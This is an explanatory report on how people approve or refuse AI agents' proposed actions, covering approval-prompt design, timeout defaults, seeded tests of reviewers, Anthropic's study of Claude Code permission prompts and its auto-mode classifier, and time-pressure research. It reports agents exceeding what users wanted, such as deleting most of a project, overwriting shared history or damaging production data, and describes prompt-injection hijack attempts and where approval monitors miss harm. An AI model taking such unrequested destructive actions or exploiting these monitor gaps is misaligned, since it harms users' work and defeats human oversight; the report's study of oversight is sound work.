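# How time pressure and blocking defaults shape human approval of AI agent actions

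## How agents ask for approval and how review is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of these actions can destroy work or leak data, so many agents stop at certain points to ask a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. This request is called an approval prompt. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them.

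Asking a person to approve an agent's action assumes that the person will read the request and refuse a bad one. Whether that happens depends partly on the person and the action. It also depends on whether work stops until someone answers, whether there is a time limit, and what happens if nobody replies. Researchers studied these conditions long before AI agents existed, in security warnings, interruptions at work and hospital alerts.

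### From proposal to execution

A coding agent that has edited some files might next run the project's tests with the command `npm test`, which in a JavaScript project starts whatever script the configuration file lists under "test". The language model cannot run anything itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the command line) and what to do with it. The software around the model, often called the harness, determines whether the call is executed.

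In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that decision takes up to six steps, according to the company's developer documentation. First, hooks, which are small programs written by the developer, can refuse a call outright. The harness then checks the call against deny rules, which block any match, and ask rules, which send any match to a person. Next, the session's permission mode may approve whole classes of action, such as file edits inside the working folder. If the call is still undecided and matches an allow rule, it runs. Otherwise, it goes to a function that asks a person.

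Whoever wrote the rules therefore makes many of the approval decisions before any prompt appears. A developer who once answered "don't ask again" for `npm test` will not be asked the next time. Anthropic warns that any safety check a developer places in the final function silently misses calls that an earlier step approved. Counts of people's answers likewise leave out every call that a rule allowed.

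When a tool call needs a person's approval, the harness has to store it while the person decides. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness for personal agents that pauses before the tool runs, saves the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call, and sends them to the user, who can approve, refuse or change the request. If the user refuses, the harness sends the model a message saying so, and the model can plan around the refusal.

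A person can also step in later. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists five forms of human authority: approval before execution, approval only in high-risk situations, the power to interrupt at any time, the power to take over, and inspection afterwards. With `npm test`, a person could approve the command before it runs, be asked about it only if the harness rates it as risky, stop the tests partway, take over and run them, or read the log afterwards.

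A blocking prompt is an approval prompt that stops the agent's work until somebody answers. Claude Code uses blocking prompts. The function that asks the developer for approval pauses execution, and according to Anthropic it can stay pending indefinitely. If the developer goes to lunch before approving a test run, neither the tests nor the steps after them will have run when the developer returns.

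Queued approval avoids the standstill by letting the agent continue with work that does not depend on the held command. For example, the harness can hold `npm test` for review while the agent writes documentation. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has the mechanism needed for this. A command that needs approval immediately returns an identification number, and the outcome follows later if a person approves it. However, files can change while a request waits, so an approved command may no longer do what it would have done when the agent proposed it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for rules that govern high-risk agents while they run, addresses this by tying each approval to the exact versions of the context, rules and inputs that the reviewer saw.

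In after-the-fact review, the tests run first and the person looks afterwards, when they can only undo or correct what happened. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the delay into three lags: from the agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to human review, and from that review to a remedy. They cite an incident OpenAI disclosed, in which its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended only two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after human review had begun.

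Both queued approval and after-the-fact review count as asynchronous review, since the reviewer chooses the time. Only queued approval can still prevent the action.

### Stopping, deadlines, silence and the nearest button

Discussions of approval often conflate four design choices: whether the agent stops, whether there is a deadline, what happens if no one responds, and which button is easiest to press. Claude Code's prompt stops the agent and sets no deadline. OpenClaw's request sets a deadline, but the tool call returns without waiting for it. Some products with timers stop the agent briefly and then run the action.

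The timeout default determines whether the system runs the action, refuses it or keeps waiting when the deadline passes. OpenClaw treats a request that nobody decides in time as denied. A separate setting applies when the prompt cannot reach anyone because no screen is connected. The operator can have OpenClaw refuse the command, allow it only if it is on an approved list, or allow it outright, and refusal is the default. In Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode, the harness denies every call that would otherwise have led to a prompt. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, the system records a required review as pending, not approved, if nobody has assigned a reviewer.

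Refusing takes more work than approving in the `npm test` prompt that Anthropic reproduces in its documentation. The prompt describes the command as "Run the test suite" and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the developer; and no. Three of the four approve, and a plain yes comes first. The second answer saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same code repository. Approval needs no explanation, but a "no" without a comment ends the agent's turn, so the developer has to give a new instruction. To refuse and have the agent carry on, the developer has to type a reason.

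Much of the confusion comes from the word "default", which people use both for the preselected or most convenient answer and for what happens when no one answers. In Claude Code, the convenient answer is yes, but if the developer doesn't answer, the tests don't run.

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed description of such prompts so far. Their taxonomy of runtime approval has six dimensions and covers research prototypes and security add-ons as well as the products.

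| Dimension | Most common in products | Other forms |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command or call | A batch, a whole plan, a set of file changes, wider permissions |
| How finely | Command by command | Per tool, per plan, per session, or varying with risk |
| What triggers the prompt | No single pattern | Every action, a step outside a sandbox, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule, low confidence of the agent |
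| Which answers are possible | Allow or deny, with an option to remember | Edit the action first, add a comment, choose between levels of permission |
| How the design limits fatigue | "Always allow" | Automatic approval inside a sandbox, one approval for a plan or a session, no prompts at all |
| What the person sees | The raw command | An explanation of the risk, a comparison of old and new files, a summary that opens up on demand |

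(A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a command can touch.) The less common kinds of approval come with richer displays, such as file comparisons and plans, while the everyday prompt shows one line of code. Wang and colleagues define runtime approval as the category that pauses the agent, so the pause is part of the definition, and none of the taxonomy's six categories addresses deadlines or what a lack of response means.

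### What a careful look is worth

Suppose the prompt for `npm test` is on the screen. To read it properly, the developer has to open the script behind the command, and that takes time. Reading pays only if

p × d × L > cost of reading

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that reading reveals the harm if it is there, and L the loss if the harmful action runs. Say that one such command in a thousand does damage (p = 0.1%), that reading exposes the damage half the time (d = 0.5), and that the damage costs 600 minutes, or ten hours of repair. Then 0.001 × 0.5 × 600 comes to 0.3 minutes. Eighteen seconds of reading break even, and anything longer costs more than it saves on average.

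A blocking prompt takes up the agent's time as well as the developer's, because the agent idles while the developer reads. If the developer values the agent's time as much as their own, each second of reading counts as two seconds lost, and the justified reading time drops to nine seconds even though the danger is unchanged. Refusing also delays the work, since the agent must then find another route or wait for new instructions. Approval is the quickest way to resume work, so a blocking prompt can favour it even when the action would stay blocked forever without a response.

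With queued approval, the agent can do other work while it waits, so less of its time is lost and the justified reading time rises back towards eighteen seconds. After-the-fact review also avoids the wait, but L then covers only the loss that a person can still prevent. If half of the ten-hour loss can no longer be prevented by the time anyone looks, the justified reading time is nine seconds again.

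It is hard to say how much time agents spend waiting for approval in practice. Pistillo and colleagues quote a statement by Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, but that figure covers all kinds of input, not just approvals.

This calculation is a model with three invented inputs. It does not show that real reviewers stop reading at nine seconds, or that they make any such calculation. It also assumes that the person reading the prompt bears the loss. An employee who clicks through a prompt may be risking ten hours of somebody else's time, and would then have less reason to read for even nine seconds.

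The least certain input is probably d, the chance that reading the prompt reveals harm. The line `npm test` names no file and shows no effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the same point about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like these played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. If reading the prompt reveals harm only one time in ten, it is worth 3.6 seconds in the example, or 1.8 with the idle agent included, and a quick yes looks more like a fair judgement of how little the prompt shows than like carelessness. OpenClaw is stricter and refuses to run a command on the strength of an approval if it cannot tie the command to one identifiable file. It gives package scripts, which include `npm test`, as an example.

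Some evidence suggests that people respond to these quantities in the direction the model implies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a trade-off between effort and benefit that becomes rational once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It also reports research on overreliance, the acceptance of a machine's wrong output, in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. It cautions that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about the review of suggestions apply to actions that an agent takes by itself, a limitation that also affects how much of the older literature can be applied to agents.

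*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a related model for deciding which actions should go to a person in the first place. It compares the cost of reviewing one action, c, with the expected harm from an unreviewed one, h. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise. (This is the reading rule above with d set to 1 and h in place of p × L.) If errors spread through later unreviewed actions at a rate β, and h is smaller than c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / 2βh, as long as that is no more than 1. In the book's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, this share is 0.78, so a person sees about a fifth of the actions. This model is also conceptual, not an estimate from data.

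Neither calculation accounts for reading getting harder as the day goes on, which it surely does. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. At eighteen seconds each, the first reviewer would spend a minute and a half a day and the second two and a half hours. The paper argues that by the three-hundredth routine approval, a tired person will keep clicking and let a malicious request through. Letting the agent keep working while its requests wait does not solve this problem, because the reviewer still has five hundred requests to read.

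### Approval rates, catch rates and planted errors

Judging whether an approval arrangement works requires measuring the reviewers' catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions they refuse, and their false refusal rate, the share of acceptable actions they refuse. The approval rate, the share of all requests they approve, is easier to obtain but is not very informative by itself. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who reads carefully, refusing nine of the 10 harmful requests and 1% of the rest, approves about 98% of all requests. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 1% of requests at random approves 99%, but catches on average only 1% of the harmful ones.

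| | Reads well | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 10 | 9 | 0.1 on average |
| Acceptable requests refused, of 990 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 1% |
| False refusal rate | 1% | 1% |
| Approval rate | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, because when only 1% of requests are harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by just one point. A small change in the rules for which requests reach a person can have a larger effect. If a team adds an allow rule for commands that everyone considers safe, those easy approvals are no longer counted, and the approval rate falls even though nobody is reading more closely than before.

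The catch rate is harder to measure, since in ordinary work no one knows which requests were harmful until something goes wrong, and when only one request in a thousand is harmful, there are few cases to count. A seeded test solves this by placing known bad actions among the real requests. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners check, and clinical laboratories must process samples for which only the examiners know the correct results. For AI companies, they propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and reporting the share that both automatic monitors and human reviewers miss. For decisions reserved for people, they suggest planting flawed proposals from agents and counting how often people override them.

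*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft scheme for banks that sorts agents into tiers by autonomy. An agent qualifies for the tier in which "a person approves every material action" only if the approval records show that the approvals have substance. If the records show reflexive acceptance, the agent is placed in a more autonomous tier, however it is configured. Part of the evidence would come from wrong but harmless proposals that the system injects at intervals and blocks before they take effect.

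Measuring review also requires knowing the right answer in each case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes invented cases, where the designer knows the answer, from replays of real near misses, where a reviewer with ample time and resources should first work it out. The difference between that reviewer's verdict and what people catch under a normal workload then measures how much the workload impairs review. This is close to the ideal comparison for a study of time pressure.

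Small seeded tests are imprecise. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but it would also make bad requests more common than in real life, which gives reviewers more reason to read the requests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. They also found no published seeded test of the human reviewers who work behind AI companies' automatic monitors, although one exists for Claude Code's permission prompts.

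Software already records decision time, which makes it a convenient substitute for other measures of review, but the usual figure runs from when a request appears to when someone answers it. If a developer returns from lunch and approves `npm test` without reading it, the recorded time may be forty minutes. Short times are also ambiguous, because someone who knows the project's test script well may need only a second to make a sound decision. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose reading approval times alongside the rates at which people edit and reject proposals, and alongside samples of the reviews themselves. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code from agents, uses the effort reviewers put into their comments to argue that approval rises over time while scrutiny declines. Reid and colleagues would record the age of the queue separately from the time a reviewer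 spends on each item, and consider both alongside the share of planted errors caught. When the load exceeds a preset limit, they would have the system slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

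## Permission prompts in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped using approval prompts as the normal check on Claude Code's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. To support the change, Anthropic published a test of its prompts in which 1,053 people each faced one planted dangerous command, along with figures on how developers answer prompts in ordinary work.

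### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited and paid the testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

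The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. Researchers have measured habituation more directly with security warnings. The decline accounts for only a small part of the failure, though, because testers at the start of a session already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had done as well as that early group, the catch rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%, or about 36 more refusals among 1,053 people.

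Part of the decline may also come from who was in the late group. Testers who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner than those who stop to read, so the late group may have contained more people who never read prompts. Each session had only one dangerous command, so no tester faced one both early and late in the same session. The published figures therefore cannot separate a change in individual testers from a difference between the early and late groups.

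### What a person adds to the classifier

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%), and its block rate stayed flat as sessions went on. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other counts in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
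|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having a person answer every prompt on top of the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

A weak reviewer can still be useful behind a strong one if the two miss different things, but the testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped six of those 116 commands, or 5%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. Some of the commands may have looked harmless to both, but this is a guess because Anthropic does not list them.

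The table omits false refusals, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands during the study, or how often the classifier would have blocked them. Anthropic's earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, so its 89% score probably did not come from blocking nearly everything.

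According to the same account, the classifier does not check file reads or edits inside the project folder. Shell commands and most other actions go through a fast check that errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions when used alone. Actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons step by step before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A developer answering a permission prompt does see the agent's description of the action, which may be a reassuring label like "Run the test suite".

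The classifier does worse on subtler dangers. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic tested in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic collected some of the 52 cases because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do stop some dangerous commands, though nobody knows what share. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

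Outside tests of the classifier have had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate for auto mode than Anthropic had reported. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that automatic approvers that judge only the text of a command miss harm hidden in the code the command runs.

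In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, and none succeeded in auto mode. However, Anthropic also reports that such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models with no permission checks. The models' own resistance therefore explains most of the result, since it left the classifier almost nothing to stop.

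### Prompts in ordinary use

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier engineering account. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. But careful and careless reviewers have almost the same approval rate when harmful requests are rare, so neither figure shows much about how carefully users review. The rise could come from users paying less attention or from the agent proposing fewer bad actions.

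Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This at least shows that they are willing to disagree with the agent. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, even if they see no danger in it. In the current interface, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the button reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Rejecting a plan also interrupts less than refusing a command, because the work hasn't begun. Experiments would have to vary these differences to find out which ones matter, as later studies of plans and standing rules have begun to do.

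Many developers have set Claude Code to show fewer prompts or none. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every shell command, because a Python script can also delete files or send data. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had ever switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

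For many developers, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review at all. Auto mode is a clear improvement for them, even if a careful reviewer would do better. Anthropic says it had this group in mind. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of file damage and related flaws. The way users reviewed the agent's actions, or didn't, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. Uninformative prompts were involved in 31, some of which are also among the 80. According to the paper, people start to allow everything when prompts are frequent and uninformative.

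In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a single word in one file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to skip future prompts for that editing command. Choosing this option saves effort on every later edit but removes the chance to refuse a bad one. In another report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

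Most of these reports come from GitHub, where developers go to describe problems, and nobody files a report about a prompt that worked. The reports help explain how prompts fail, but they can't be used to calculate how often people who left the prompts on caught a bad action.

### Harm in flagged sessions

To find out whether auto mode prevents damage in real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those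 in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, though, so a difference in how often sessions were flagged could produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm, so that the two modes were equally safe. If the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares would be the reported 6.3% and 2.4%. Nothing suggests that the real numbers looked like this, but we can't rule it out without knowing the number of sessions in each mode and the share flagged.

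Developers also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers who follow this advice do some of the most dangerous work in manual sessions. Those sessions would then contain more production-level damage even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it.

Manual sessions are also an imperfect measure of human review. Allow rules apply in manual mode too, so some of the harm may have come from commands that nobody saw. If so, part of auto mode's advantage would come from ignoring broad allow rules, which a stricter manual mode could also do.

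### Approving less and interrupting more

A developer can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people move towards this style as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

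Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work. The Decoder was less impressed, observing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience but users still leave more than nine in ten turns uninterrupted.

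The interruption rate's relevance to safety depends on why people interrupt. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people had enough help to carry on, or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although the corrections may include a few such cases. The figures show that experienced users are still paying some attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions these users catch.

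Experience may not be the cause of the change, either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time started new users with manual approval. The data cover only people who signed up since September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within those few months was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

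Anthropic concludes from these data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The seeded test supports Anthropic's doubt about requiring approval for every action, but it provides no evidence for replacing approval with monitoring, because none of the testers supervised an agent that way.

### Why the testers said yes

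Anthropic's test shows that people facing a series of permission prompts can miss a very obvious danger, but it gives much weaker evidence about why. The study didn't vary the deadline or whether the agent stopped to wait for an answer, and it compared people with a classifier rather than comparing different ways of arranging human review. The 910 testers who approved the dangerous command might have refused it if it had waited in a queue while the agent did other work, or they might still have approved it.

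The commands were clearly dangerous, so reading them would probably have revealed the harm. But the testers had no projects of their own at stake and so almost nothing to lose. By the calculation of how long a prompt is worth reading, skipping the text could have been a sensible use of their time, which may partly explain their behaviour. Developers who might lose their own database have a much stronger reason to read.

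Other features of the study bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. A clearly dangerous command is also easier to catch than an `npm test` that runs a malicious script. It is therefore hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high for developers at work.

Their skill is also uncertain. Anthropic's article describes them as paid professional testers, but the caption of its chart, reproduced in the programmer Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests software for a living may not know what every shell command does. Willison finds the general result easy to believe because confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the classifier still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would also like more independent confirmation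 of Anthropic's security claims, especially those about hidden instructions.

That request is fair because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the test to justify a change to it. A gap of 800 commands to six is far too large to be due to chance, and commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong. That interest matters more for the choices behind the counts, such as which commands qualified as clearly dangerous. A set of subtler commands could have produced a much smaller gap.

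### Fewer prompts or better reviewers

Anthropic's answer to these results is to take routine decisions away from people. It had already written in its first announcement of auto mode, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the default prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. It now reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

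Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same fatigue but conclude that developers and employers should redesign oversight around the reviewer's needs. Someone who uses an agent has to do their own work while judging the agent's actions, tracking its plan and foreseeing the consequences. The more the agent does, the less practice the person gets at the task, and the less they know about the state of the work when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

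Some of their remedies change how reviewers make each decision. A reviewer might record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The agent could also finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together. Other remedies fall to employers, who could plant known errors, give reviewers who miss them a break or different work, and make sure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it.

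Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also reject the objection that clearer explanations would be enough, arguing that a tired reviewer won't study an explanation either and that no interface can make up for a session that has gone on too long. They admit that users may dislike systems designed to curb overreliance, and that recording how carefully employees review is workplace surveillance.

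The two positions partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include automatic checks and limits on what needs approval, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. They differ on how much a better-supported reviewer could achieve. In Anthropic's test, a person added only about half a percentage point to what the classifier caught, which seems to count against human review. Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably answer that the test measured the kind of badly supported reviewer they want to replace.

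The early testers' results are a stronger objection to that reply. If breaks and rotation only returned reviewers to the state they started a session in, the catch rate would still be only about 17%. Larger gains would have to come from changing what reviewers see, what they know and what they stand to lose. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals cover these, but their position paper draws on research in other fields and does not test the combined proposals on people who approve agents' actions.

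Catching what the classifier misses would take even a good reviewer a lot of work. A reviewer who caught half of the 116 commands it missed would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0% to about 94.5%. To find them, the reviewer would have to check every action the classifier allowed, including 99.6% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's internal data.

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. According to Anthropic, the blocked action goes onto a list, where the developer can approve it later and let the agent try again. This works much like queued approval in which unanswered requests are refused. Prompts that pause the agent return only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The list should be short, since Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, found at least one block in only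 about 10% of its sessions.

However, the list contains only actions that the classifier has already stopped. Developers can use it to correct a false refusal, but they never see the harmful actions that got through, so their review can't raise the catch rate. It can lower the rate if they carelessly approve a harmful action that the classifier had stopped.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an earlier system, built by an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, that gave people a more useful role. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to the workplace chat service Slack for a person to review. A developer who used to face a hundred prompts a day would then face about ten, and could still refuse an action that the model had not blocked. But testers who had answered only a few prompts still missed most of the dangerous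 commands, so reducing the number of prompts would probably not be enough unless the remaining ones also gave people more information.

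## Judging a machine's proposal against the clock

Anthropic's test of permission prompts did not vary how long people had to answer, so it cannot show how a deadline affects their decisions. Psychologists have studied deadlines with other kinds of machine proposals, including judgments of whether two photographs show the same person, estimates of how much of a tissue sample is tumour, and plans for an aircraft's descent. Hurried people usually made more mistakes in these experiments. It is less clear whether they also accepted more of the machine's mistakes. That question matters most for approval, because a reviewer has to catch the occasional bad action.

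### How hurry changes a decision

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with a drift-diffusion model. Picture a reviewer's state of mind as a point on a line that runs from 0 to a. The point starts at z, and everything the reviewer notices moves it up or down a little. If it reaches a, they refuse the action, and if it reaches 0, they approve. Some of the movement is random, because people misread things and notice them in a haphazard order. For a harmful action, though, the point drifts upwards on average, at a speed v that depends on how plainly the request shows the harm. With random movement of a standard size (unit noise), the chance of a refusal is

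P(refuse) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

A reviewer with plenty of time can wait for a lot of evidence, which corresponds to a large a. A deadline forces them to decide on less. With v = 1, a neutral reviewer, who starts halfway (z = a/2), refuses 88% of harmful actions when a is 2 but only 73% when a is 1. The average decision takes about 70% less time at the lower value.

People who review agents' actions probably start closer to approval than to refusal, since nearly everything they have seen was harmless. If they start a quarter of the way from approval to refusal, they refuse 64% of harmful actions without time pressure and 46% with it. The table also includes a reviewer who leans towards refusal, and the same calculation for acceptable actions, where the drift runs towards approval at the same speed.

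| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused: a = 2 | a = 1 | Acceptable actions refused: a = 2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards approval (z = a/4) | 64% | 46% | 3% | 10% |
| Neutral (z = a/2) | 88% | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| Leans towards refusal (z = 3a/4) | 97% | 90% | 36% | 54% |

As a shrinks further, the evidence matters less, and the chance of refusal approaches z/a for every action, good or bad. A deadline thus amplifies the reviewer's existing leaning, whether towards approval or refusal. When hurried, the reviewer who leans towards refusal still catches 90% of the harmful actions but refuses more than half of the acceptable ones.

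The approval rate would be misleading here. If 1% of requests are harmful, the reviewer who leans towards approval approves 96% of all requests without time pressure and 89% with it. The deadline lowers this reviewer's catch rate by 18 percentage points, but the lower approval rate could make the reviewer look stricter.

When a request gives no hint of harm, as with `npm test`, v is 0 and the chance of refusal is z/a, no matter how long the reviewer looks.

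These numbers are invented, and the model is simplified. It treats evidence as arriving steadily, but the danger in a command may lie in one word that the reviewer either reads or skips. It also assumes that time pressure doesn't change how inclined the reviewer is to approve. If a neutral reviewer also began to favour approval, because approving is the quickest way to dismiss the prompt, their catch rate would fall from 88% to 46%.

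### Faces and tissue samples

People in a hurry might follow a machine's advice more often because they have less information of their own, which helps them if the advice is good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore distinguishes overreliance from following advice in general. Only overreliance resembles a reviewer's failure to catch a harmful action, but some experiments on time pressure measure it poorly or not at all.

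In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. After answering, they saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

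People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. This is partly because people made more mistakes when they had only two seconds to look, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right and had more occasions to switch. Across all conditions, switching raised accuracy from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it, with the largest gain at two seconds. Copying the system every time would have given 92.3%.

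There is much less evidence on wrong advice, because the system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs. On those pairs, the share of correct answers fell once people saw the system's verdict, losing 31% of its initial value after ten seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 44% after two. The pattern was not statistically significant, though it is what one would expect if hurry made people accept more errors. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with an easier set of faces, also produced no significant effects. People's confidence in their first answer made a more visible difference. They gave in to the system's wrong verdict on 33% of the pairs where they had guessed and 7% of those where they had felt sure.

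Experts show a similar split between following advice and following bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

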